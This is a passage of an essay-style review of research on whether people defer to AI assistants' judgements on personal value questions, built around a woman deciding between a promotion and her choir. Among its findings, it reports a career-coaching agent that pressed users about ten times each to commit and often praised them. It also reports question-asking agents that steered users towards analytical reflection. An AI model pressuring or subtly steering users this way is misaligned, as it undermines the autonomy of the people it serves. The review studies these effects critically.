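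People can ask for a judgement without thinking the source is wise or fair. When the researchers asked donors why they took personal matters to an AI, 81% said it was available when they needed it, 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% said it felt less judgmental than a person. This last reason complicates the argument, because people who like an assistant for not judging them may be slow to hear a judgement in its questions, though they might also be more shaken if they did hear one.

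Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly identified the role they gave the assistant most often. In their own accounts, having it lay out considerations without deciding was the second most common role, but in their messages it was the second least common. Surveys that ask people whether they treat AI as an authority may therefore underestimate how often they do.

#### The experiment with 520 people

Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to test whether beliefs about AI cause oracle use. Each of 520 participants chose a dilemma from a list, such as whether to take a job offer or contact a friend they had lost touch with, and discussed their own version of it with a partner. The researchers told 266 participants that the partner was an AI and 254 that it was another participant. Everyone actually talked to one of three AI models, and the researchers instructed the models to play a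 human in the second group.

People who thought they were talking to an AI made oracle-style requests in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for people who thought they were talking to a person. About 65% of the first group made at least one such request, compared with 51% of the second.

The groups differed in more than the label, because a model playing a human also writes differently. The researchers therefore looked separately at each participant's second message, sent after only one reply from the partner. The gap remained, at 16.9% against 7.9%, though that reply could have contributed to it.

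A chatbot's behaviour does seem to matter. The researchers also analysed a three-week study of 1,015 people. In that study, a chatbot that flattered users and one that challenged them received slightly more oracle-style requests (5.4% and 5.5%) than a balanced one (4.4%). That difference is much smaller than the one between the labels, but the chatbots' instructions were different too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the label's apparent effect was due to behaviour.

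The results on perceptions are less tidy than premise 3 would suggest:

| Perception or trait | Result |
|---|---|
| Warmth of the metaphor a participant chose for AI | Warmer metaphors went with more oracle use |
| Positivity of that metaphor | More positive metaphors went with more oracle use, but the link weakened when the researchers left out writing requests |
| Individual differences named in the registered plan | None predicted oracle use |
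| Trustworthiness of the partner | No significant difference between the AI and human labels |
| Quality of the partner's replies | Higher under the AI label, but not after the researchers excluded people who doubted that their "human" partner was human |

The researchers suggest that people consult assistants in this way because they see them as both warm and competent. However, the researchers rated the metaphors only for warmth and positivity, so competence is a guess, and they did not test impartiality. People asked for more judgements from the supposed AI than from the supposed human, but did not find the AI more trustworthy. They may think that an AI is meant to give answers, and that it would be rude to ask a stranger to make decisions about their lives.

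Participants who thought they were talking to an AI also didn't change their minds about their dilemmas more than the others did. Premise 4 covers whether people follow what an assistant seems to think.

### What happens when people doubt its impartiality

If an assistant's perceived impartiality gives it influence, it should have less influence when people doubt that impartiality. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed such a belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which was told to change their minds without making anything up.

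Before the conversation, one group read nothing. A second read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and are not "definitive sources of truth". A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A fourth read this and also facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

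| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the chief executive's ties to that party | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning about bias and unreliability had no detectable effect on how persuasive ChatGPT was. People became harder to persuade only when they read that it was biased against their own side. This suggests that the partisan warnings didn't work just by making ChatGPT seem less accurate, since the general warning should have done that too.

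Most of the negative effect came from the warning about training data, which didn't mention anyone who stood to gain. A slant was enough to put people off, and evidence of a possible stake added little. This suggests the woman would be more guarded if she read that assistants tend to favour careers over hobbies, even if she still believed this one had nothing to gain from her decision. A notice at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes would probably not have the same effect.

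Warned participants stayed interested, and those who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more. If the woman were suspicious of the assistant, she might similarly defend her choice instead of ignoring the question.

More than two-thirds of the persuasive effect remained even with the strongest warning. Some participants may not have believed the warning, but ChatGPT had also given them arguments, which can convince people who distrust their source. "Are you sure you won't regret that?" contains no argument, so suspicion might weaken its effect more, although innuendo can also influence people who distrust its source. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test questions or personal choices. Their topics have a political side, but ChatGPT was defending a consensus among economists, and there is no such consensus about personal choices like the one about the choir.

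Another set of experiments separates the belief that a machine has no stake in the outcome from the belief that it is competent. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports studies that described companies with either an AI or a human executive in charge of checking that the company followed ethical rules. To keep competence equal, the researchers told participants that both had completed the same training. In a version about a bank, 299 people rated how strongly they believed the checker had ulterior motives. The AI averaged 3.02 out of seven and the executive 4.36. People also preferred having the AI do the checking, and the difference in perceived motives statistically accounted for part of that preference.

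The participants had a specific reason to suspect the executive, because they had read that the bank paid its executives according to profits. This makes the comparison less general but closer to the choir case, where the woman's manager and conductor both want something from her.

People can also come to see ulterior motives in a machine. In another of these experiments, some participants read that the AI checker had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. They rated its ulterior motives at 4.84, compared with 2.89 among participants who had not read this. People seem to assume that a machine has no stake until they learn something that suggests otherwise.

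### Studies that find no advantage for AI

Several experiments gave participants the same text under different labels and mostly found that people did not consider it more credible when they thought a machine wrote it. This suggests that the machine heuristic is not a strong and general habit.

Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, had people judge news articles and social media posts with either an AI or a human named as the author. Participants found AI and human authors about equally credible, except that they believed social media posts slightly more when the named author was human. Their existing attitudes to AI made no difference. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short factual tweet labelled as coming from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The label had no significant overall effect on how credible, objective or biased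 the source seemed.

Jung and colleagues found that people who believed in the machine heuristic gave more favourable ratings, but in the sample as a whole they did so for the human journalist as well as the bot. The questionnaire may partly measure trust in news sources in general. The two labels produced different ratings only among the strongest believers, and the researchers found this in an analysis they ran after seeing the main results.

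The experiment by Wischnewski and Krämer comes closer to a value question because its article argued for or against gender-neutral language in German. They analysed the answers of 394 people who had an opinion on this. Overall, participants found the article equally trustworthy whether the researchers attributed it to a journalist or a news algorithm, but those who believed in the machine heuristic trusted it more when it was attributed to the algorithm.

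They had also predicted that people would accept an unwelcome message more easily from a machine, but participants who disagreed with the article trusted the machine and the journalist equally, and those who agreed with it trusted the machine less. The woman's case involves an unwelcome message, since the assistant seems to doubt a decision she has already made. On this evidence, she would not find that doubt more believable coming from a machine than from a person.

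These results are evidence against the claim that people trust AI more than they trust people, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. Journalists are professionals with some standing, so people don't generally distrust an assistant that seems about as credible as a journalist. If a question keeps its force until the listener has a reason to be suspicious, equal credibility is enough. The results are stronger evidence against the machine heuristic as an explanation, because most people seem to judge an AI's text much as they would judge a person's.

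### Machines and moral decisions

Research on who should make moral decisions challenges premise 3 more directly. Nyilasy and colleagues review studies in which people resist letting AI make these decisions. People tend to see AI as logical and focused on outcomes, but they think morality requires a human mind that can feel compassion and understand a situation from the inside. They are uneasy, for instance, about self-driving cars weighing one life against another. They also want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, which is hard when a system's reasoning is obscure.

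The preference for AI in the experiments with ethical rules doesn't contradict this, because somebody else had already decided what was right and the AI only had to apply the decision without favouritism. A value question has no settled rule to apply. The woman may believe that the assistant is perfectly impartial and still think it cannot know what she would be giving up, because it has never sung in a choir.

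This resistance may be weaker in her case than in the research, which mostly concerns machines that decide what happens to people, because the assistant leaves the decision to her. People who would object to an algorithm choosing their career may still ask it which career to choose, and the chat records show that many do. But those records come from people who already use assistants, so they leave out anyone who finds the idea of asking one absurd.

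In the 2026 conversations that Cheng and colleagues analysed, oracle-style requests, which ask the AI for a judgement, were more common among men, people aged 34 and under, and people who used AI at least once a week. The donated histories showed a similar age pattern, but with only 52 donors it could have been chance.

The topic of the question probably matters too, because an assistant can seem informed about a value question that has a factual side, as the question about regret does. The woman might laugh if the assistant asked whether singing is worth more than money. But when it asks about regret, she may suspect that it has read thousands of accounts by people who turned down promotions, and that most of them regretted it.

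## Whether people defer to AI on questions of value

Premise 4 is that people tend to defer to what they believe an AI assistant thinks. But people can ask for a judgement without following it. In the experiment in *LLMs as Oracles*, a source presented as an AI didn't change people's minds any more than one presented as a human.

Older experiments on whether people follow machines used tasks with right answers, while newer ones gave people an AI's views on moral and personal matters. These studies all concern answers, advice or whole conversations, and none tests a single question like "Are you sure you won't regret that?" Experiments in which the AI asks the questions are separate from these. The studies here can show how readily people yield to a view an AI has stated, but the woman with the choir has to guess whether the assistant has a view at all.

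### Automation bias

In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying planes, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier worked with NASA to study automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking and judging for oneself. In *Automation*, a final report on some of this research, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite other signs that it is wrong. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

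In an experiment by Skitka, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. While using a joystick to follow a moving target, they had to press a button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but said the map and gauges were always right.

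The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong prompts. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct reading was on the screen, and only one student followed none.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

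A second experiment, with 144 students, tested ways to reduce the errors. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" next to each prompt made a significant difference. Telling students beforehand about the two kinds of error helped, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

Professionals made such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Attempts to make the pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. If the woman gave way to the assistant, she might similarly remember having had doubts about the choir all along.

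### Trust, reliance and persuasion

Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability rather than trusting it too much. On average they estimated that 82% of its prompts were correct, when the true figure was 94%, and they knew that the gauges were even more reliable.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as being willing to make oneself vulnerable to someone, and reliance as acting on their advice. By these definitions, the students relied on the aid more than their trust in it warranted. Those who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors, so some may have stopped seeing checking as their job.

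A student who followed every prompt would usually have been right, so reliance is not a fault in itself. Automation bias is reliance that persists even when a better source is available and contradicts the machine.

Persuasion is also different, because it works through reasons, and Skitka's aid gave none. A student who pressed the wrong button had not been persuaded of anything about the gauge, and may not have looked at it.

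People can also consult an AI without intending to rely on it. Park and colleagues showed 121 people replies from three AI advisers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The researchers used a questionnaire to work out which option each person's values favoured. When participants chose which adviser they would ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that appealed to their values but recommended the option those values did not favour. When asked which adviser they would let act on their behalf in a new task, participants answered "none" 38% of the time, compared with 12% when the adviser would only be consulted. Some people apparently want an AI to challenge them, as long as they make the decision themselves.

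### What changes when there is no right answer

Psychologists measured automation bias on tasks with right answers so that they could count errors. In Skitka's experiment, the gauges showed the right answers. There is no comparable standard for how much the woman's evenings are worth, so if she accepts the promotion, nobody can count her decision as a commission error.

Checking is also harder for the woman than it was for the students. The gauge gave them the same reading whatever the aid had announced, but by the time she checks the assistant's apparent doubt against her own priorities, the doubt may have changed how those priorities seem to her.

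The idea of an omission error carries over somewhat better. The assistant asked whether she would regret turning the job down, but not whether she would regret taking it. If she thinks only about the regret it mentioned, she could miss something that matters to her, much as the students missed a gauge.

Researchers who study values usually compare people who have received different advice. If an AI tells half of them "yes" and the other half "no", and the two groups then answer differently, the advice has influenced them, whichever answer is better. This method cannot show that people were wrong to be influenced.

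### Moral advice with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used this method in May 2023 with 1,269 people. The participants considered a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant read a piece of advice before deciding whether pushing the stranger would be right.

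ChatGPT wrote the advice in December 2022, when it sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it. Half the participants read the advice with ChatGPT's supporting argument, and half read only the sentence with the recommendation. The researchers also told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor", a label they treat as meaning a human. The table shows how many participants then said pushing the stranger was right.

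| Source of the advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither including an argument nor changing the source had a statistically significant effect. Advice without an argument is the cleaner test of deference because it gave people no reasons to weigh, and it influenced them just as much.

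Attributing the advice to a moral adviser instead of ChatGPT changed how people rated it. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the moral adviser's moral authority at 2.91 on average and ChatGPT's at 2.28. But among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found the same text more plausible. When the advice included an argument, they rated its plausibility at 4.31, compared with 3.79 among those who thought it came from the moral adviser.

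Krügel and colleagues think that people followed the advice first and justified doing so afterwards, and that those who couldn't appeal to the adviser's authority told themselves the advice made sense. If so, people who defer to an assistant may sincerely report that its reasoning convinced them.

These results support premise 4, but they suggest that perceived authority matters less than the argument claims, since people saw ChatGPT as less authoritative but were influenced by it about as much. The experiment also had no control group without advice, so it cannot show how far either recommendation moved people from their original views. Other research finds that most people think pushing the stranger is wrong, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect. Unlike the woman, the participants did not have to live with the consequences of their answers.

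### A human majority and a machine

A second experiment, reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), found that reasons matter a great deal. It adapted a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch made famous in the 1950s, in which actors all give the same wrong answer to see whether a real participant will go along.

In Russia, 165 participants each considered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group joined a video call with six actors. Another heard a robotic voice they believed was an AI's. A third heard the voice add a sentence or two of ethical justification to each answer. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave an answer the researchers expected most participants to reject. A control group answered without any such influence.

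The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that gave only answers did (Cohen's *d* = 0.80, meaning that the averages differed by 0.80 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect). The human majority also influenced people more than the answer-only AI did (*d* = 0.83). The influence of the AI that gave reasons did not differ significantly from that of the human majority, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

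The paper's description of its measure seems inconsistent. It calculates how far each person's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers and treats closeness as conformity. But it also says the predictions came from the control group, whose members nobody had influenced, so closeness to their answers would normally indicate independence. The comparison makes sense only if the predicted answers were the ones the actors and the AI gave, so the effect sizes deserve some caution.

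Participants also answered aloud and then wrote an answer privately, which allows a comparison that does not depend on this measure. In the group with human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that gave none. People seem to have agreed aloud with the human majority while keeping their own opinions, whereas with an AI they mostly said what they thought.

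In interviews afterwards, people from the group with actors described anxiety and fear of judgement. A participant who had heard the bare AI asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" This suggests that people feel one source of pressure, the discomfort of carrying on despite disapproval, only weakly when the disapproval comes from a machine. If an assistant's question does pressure the woman, it may have to do so by making her doubt herself.

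Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasons may change people's attitudes for longer than a crowd does, but they took no measurements after the session, so they did not test this.

#### Why the two experiments disagree

In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice was as effective without reasons as with them, while the robotic voice in Venerina's study was effective only when it gave reasons. Repetition may explain the difference. Krügel's participants read one piece of advice about one dilemma, whereas Venerina's heard a machine give one objectionable answer after another, and several of those who heard no reasons concluded that it was badly trained. People may accept an unexplained opinion until they have grounds to doubt its source, which would fit the earlier evidence that suspicion weakens a question's influence.

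The disagreement matters for the choir case because the assistant asks "Are you sure you won't regret that?" without giving reasons. If Krügel and colleagues' result applies here, the lack of reasons may not weaken the question's influence. If the later experiment's result applies instead, the woman may well ignore the question unless the assistant explains why it asked.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

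People who are unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments on this, with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant was asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

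The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so they could not mistake deference for a sensible decision to use a reliable tool. In some conditions, participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% |
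| 1b: prerecorded advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: advice on request | 17% | 1% |
| 2: the same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: advice on request | 32% | 2% |
| 3: the same, with reminders of the money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4: the same, with reminders of the money at stake | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI advice answered correctly 27.5% of the time, and people with it only 9.2%. Some of those with advice must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right, which resembles a commission error. People with advice also felt more confident. In the second experiment, their average confidence with no money at stake was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without advice.

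This much deference is surprising. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give others' advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. People deferred somewhat less when they had a few cents at stake. They asked for the AI's advice less often and got more answers right, so they could still use their own judgement.

The researchers expect similar results on any subject where an AI readily gives a confident answer, but they tested only film trivia. Someone who says "I don't know" about a film lacks a fact, but on a value question the person may still be deciding, as the woman might be about her evenings. If the assistant told her "You'd probably regret it", she might stop deliberating too early. The question it actually asked gives her no answer to adopt in place of "I don't know", and might even prompt her to say she doesn't know.

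### Do people just want a way out?

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas distressing because they must choose between two bad options, so they take any advice that lets them stop thinking about it. This explanation has little to do with AI, and it fits their finding that it made little difference whether the advice came from a person or a chatbot, or whether it included reasons. In the conformity experiment, one participant who heard the AI give reasons also said that choosing would have been harder without it.

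Two findings suggest this explanation is incomplete. People could escape the same dilemmas by following a robotic voice that gave answers without reasons, but they did so much less often than when the voice gave reasons. The film questions involved no moral distress, and participants could avoid them without penalty by saying "I don't know". Yet most of those with access to AI advice gave an answer, often the AI's.

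Neither finding is decisive. The film experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as much to a stranger. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would compare hard dilemmas with easy ones and include advice from an obviously worthless source, such as a coin toss.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't refute premise 4, because people who follow anyone's advice will follow an AI's too. It does make premises 2 and 3 less important, because an assistant would be influential for being always available, and people's belief that it is informed and impartial would add little.

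The explanation also implies that people who are still undecided are most at risk. Someone torn between the choir and the job might seize on any hint of what the assistant thinks. The woman has already decided, so she has no dilemma to escape until the question reopens the matter. She could then end her discomfort by accepting the promotion or, just as quickly, by repeating that she is sure.

### A shift without a recommendation

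An AI may affect people's priorities even if it recommends nothing. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice for three people facing real dilemmas, one after another. One person had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner wanted to live.

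After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire about their own values. The researchers used it to measure personal focus, the weight people give to values such as achievement and independence compared with values that concern other people and social order.

Participants handled the first and third dilemmas without AI. 150 of them discussed the second for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed these models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

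Compared with the people who read the summary, those who had a conversation shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the model. The effect sizes, 0.37 to 0.51, were small to medium. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement.

By the end of the third dilemma, in a session that typically took about half an hour, the shift had faded and the differences from the comparison group were close to zero. But even a brief shift could matter if the woman writes to her manager during the conversation. A shift towards achievement would presumably favour the promotion.

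It is less clear that participants were deferring to the AI. Their ratings of its intelligence, trustworthiness and other qualities did not significantly predict how far their values moved. If perceived authority had caused the shift, people who thought more highly of the AI should have moved further, although the experiment was too small to rule out a weak link. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations when they wrote their advice, so the models may have drawn more attention to some considerations than to others.

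The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time spent thinking may have contributed to the result. The participants were advising strangers, so the experiment does not show whether a conversation would shift someone's priorities about her own life.

### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do outside experiments, when no researcher has put an AI's opinion in front of them. It used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with the assistant Claude during one week in December 2025.

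One of their categories is value judgement distortion potential. It covers conversations in which the user leaves moral judgements, or the task of working out what she values, to the AI, so that the AI's values could override hers. In mild cases, she occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say. In severe cases, she systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI and might say that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

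Authority projection is a separate category for users who treat the AI's guidance as superior or definitive. A mild example is "you're the expert on this", and a moderate one is "you know better than me". In severe cases, users submit to the AI completely, and some call it "Master".

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

| Severity | Value judgement distortion potential | Authority projection |
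|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 70 conversations | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | 1 in 210 | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 3,900 |

These are shares of all conversations, including the many about software. Sharma and colleagues also measured the potential for distorted beliefs and for actions that don't fit the user's values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

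Conversations with more authority projection generally had higher rates of distortion potential. Among conversations where that potential was at least moderate, those with more authority projection were also more likely to contain signs that distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message that the AI had written. This fits premise 4, but the evidence is indirect. The analysis combined all three kinds of distortion, so it does not isolate value judgements. The definitions also overlap, because a user who says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance is both handing over a value judgement and treating the AI as an authority.

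Moderate and severe value judgement distortion potential was more than ten times as common as moderate and severe authority projection, so most people who relied on Claude for moral judgements did so without saying anything like "you know better than me". They may still have thought it, but the ratings cover only what users typed. The woman, for example, could regard the assistant as an expert on careers without telling it so.

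Sharma and colleagues found no case in the 1.5 million conversations where a user's value judgements had clearly become distorted. They don't take this as evidence that such distortion never happens, because they could detect it only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave more positive ratings than usual when there was potential for value judgement distortion. According to Anthropic, ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that the distortion had occurred.

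Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors. They found that nearly all users who let the AI make value judgements for them had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely argued with the answer. The woman instead told the assistant what she had decided, and people who volunteer a decision may be less willing to give it up than people who ask an AI to decide for them.

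## What happens when the AI asks instead of answering

In most of the studies so far, the AI told people what it thought. The AI gave the woman with the choir only a question, which some people believe is the safest thing it could give her. In *The Maieutic Machine*, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi argues that AI systems should ask people more questions, because a question leaves the thinking to the person who answers it.

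"Maieutic" comes from the Greek word for midwifery. Socrates compared himself to a midwife because he helped people bring out their own ideas. Rossi thinks this approach suits ethical problems, which rarely have an answer anyone can look up. If a user asks what the right thing to do is, the AI might ask which values are in conflict, who will be affected and what evidence would change the user's mind. On this view, "Are you sure you won't regret that?" could help the woman examine her decision and reach her own conclusion.

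Rossi also warns that whoever picks the questions steers the conversation, and that people may find this hard to notice because questions seem less directive than statements. She therefore wants such an AI to offer different ways of framing an issue and leave users free to disagree or stop. Her essay is an argument for building such systems, so it would take experiments to find out whether their questions protect people's judgement.

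### Evidence that questions help people think

An early experiment supports Rossi's view. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 participants judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion followed from the reasons given. They compared giving no help, giving explanations from an AI that was always correct, and giving questions the AI had made from the relevant information.

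People were significantly better at spotting flawed statements with the questions than with either the explanations or no help, even though they could have avoided every mistake by believing the explanations. According to the project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people more eager to check information against other sources.

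However, the improvement was in spotting flawed statements, and a question that merely made people more doubtful would also help with that. The same doubt might be misplaced when someone has made a good decision about a choir. The AI had also classified each statement before asking about it, so participants who suspected that it had a reason for asking would have been correct. The woman's assistant may have no particular reason.

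Wen and Ma (2026), in *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, came closer to value questions. They tested AI-guided exercises with 111 Chinese university students and found that guided reasoning with the AI improved students' clarity about their values and their sense of authenticity and agency. These are the benefits Rossi hopes for. But a student who had absorbed the AI's priorities might also feel clearer about her values, so feelings of clarity can't rule out deference.

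### Questions that steer without an opinion

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the steering that Rossi warns about. Its 128 participants were each in the middle of a major life decision. They first wrote down their thoughts alone, then spent at least ten turns answering questions from one of two AI agents, which were meant to help them reflect, not to suggest solutions.

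One agent tracked whether each person had written about feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience, and asked about whatever they had neglected. The other had the same goals but kept no such record. People who used this simpler agent came to write similar reflections, dominated by analytical language.

If an assistant's questions pushed the woman towards analysis, they might favour the promotion, because a salary is easier to analyse than the pleasure of singing. That is only a guess, since Tarvirdians and colleagues measured people's language and how well supported they felt, not whether the questions changed anyone's decision. They also compared two AI agents with each other, so the results cannot show whether the same questions from a human would have had a different effect.

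### Questions about the AI's own advice

Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends questions like those Danry and colleagues used, but warns that measures meant to stop people relying too heavily on AI can backfire. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reached a similarly mixed conclusion.

In one study, 108 people each made 20 decisions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They made each decision alone, then saw an AI's suggestion, and then received one of six kinds of support. For 18 of them, the support was a set of AI-generated questions that prompted them to think about the suggestion.

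The suggestions alone had a strong effect. In 94 of the 203 cases where a participant had the right answer before seeing a wrong suggestion, the participant switched to a wrong answer. The questions did not significantly improve accuracy, and the increase in engagement fell just short of statistical significance. Chen and colleagues think the questions took effort and made people scrutinise the system more, which lowered their trust in it.

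This is weak evidence because the group had only 18 people. If the finding is right, an assistant that keeps asking questions could lose some of the perceived authority that gives its questions force. But the content of the questions matters, because the ones in this experiment encouraged people to doubt the AI, while "Are you sure you won't regret that?" encourages the woman to doubt herself.

### The same questions from an agent and from a form

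In a randomised trial, Serena Soh and others asked young adults nearly the same questions in two ways. Some discussed their careers with an AI agent running on GPT-4o, and others typed their answers into a plain survey form, much like a guided journal. Both groups spent four days choosing a career goal, picking an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planning three steps, and imagining their future selves.

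The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a larger online sample, of whom 224 finished. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) summarise the results in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* and report an audit in which they classified all 17,930 messages in the conversations to find out what the agent had done.

#### How large the harm was

The two formats produced significantly different results only in the larger study. The table compares people who used the agent with those who used the form. The figures are standardised coefficients, where zero means the format made no difference.

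| Outcome | Agent compared with form |
|---|---|
| Exploring one's commitments in depth | −.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | −.07 |
| Committing to a career | −.07 |
| Making commitments | −.05 |
| Career doubt | +.04 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning in life | −.08 |
| Career flexibility | +.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +.13 |

These differences are all small. They are also between two groups that both took part in the programme, and daily surveys suggested that it helped people in either format. The people who journalled were therefore not harmed by facing the same decisions, and those who talked to the agent may only have gained less.

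Nepal and colleagues count more doubt as a worse outcome because the programme was meant to help people settle on a career, but someone with a bad plan might be better off doubting it. For the argument about pressure, the more important point is that questions from an AI can leave people less settled than questions on a form.

#### What else differed

People wrote about 1,430 words each with the agent and 1,440 with the form, so the agent's users did not simply do less of the work. But the agent did things a form cannot. In the larger study, it praised or reassured people in 52% of its messages, repeated or interpreted what they had said in 84%, and asked two or more questions at once in 42%.

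The agent also pressed people to decide. The form asked for each decision once, but the agent asked each person about ten times to settle on something, such as which of several careers felt like the best fit. In 45% of these requests it praised or reassured the person, which could make it seem to favour an option.

In about 15% of answers to these requests, people did not decide, but combined the options or said they did not know. The agent almost always asked again, and a little over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. People worded these commitments less firmly, averaging 3.82 on a five-point scale of certainty, compared with about 4.3 for decisions they made when first asked or without being asked.

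People who received more requests to decide reported more career doubt at the end, even after Nepal and colleagues controlled for initial doubt (a coefficient of .25). The researchers tested 32 associations between the agent's or participants' behaviour and later outcomes, and only this one held up after they corrected for the number of tests. Praise had no detectable link to any outcome. They therefore recommend that an agent ask for a decision once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer.

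They avoid claiming that the requests caused the doubt. An undecided person would probably receive more requests and also end up with more doubts. The association was not significant in the smaller student study. Even in the larger one, the number of *repeated* requests, which look most like pressure, did not significantly predict doubt.

#### The missing challenges

In the larger study, the agent had instructions to ask "gently challenging" questions, but only 1.2% of its messages contained a challenge, and 55% of participants never received one. The rate was about the same in the first study, where the instructions didn't mention challenges.

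The audit defined a challenge as a message that introduces a doubt, tension or counterpoint the participant had not raised. "Are you sure you won't regret that?" would probably qualify, because the woman never mentioned regret. The trial contains very few such questions, so it cannot show that challenging people caused the harm. The few challenges it does contain don't support that idea, since people who received more of them reported slightly less doubt, though the difference was not significant. The two human coders often disagreed about which messages were challenges.

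The assistant's question also differs from the requests to decide because it reopens a matter the woman had settled, while they pushed people to settle one that was still open. In both cases, the questioner seems to be waiting for a reply. Nepal and colleagues point to older experiments in which people were polite to computers and answered a computer's direct question differently from the same question on a form. They suggest that people don't mind leaving a vague answer on a form, but that refusing to answer an agent can feel like refusing a person.

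#### A coach that made people feel answerable

Another trial measured something close to this feeling. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to three groups and analysed the results of the 323 who finished and passed attention checks. Before setting three career goals, one group talked to an AI coach called Leon, another answered written questions on the same topics, and the third had no help.

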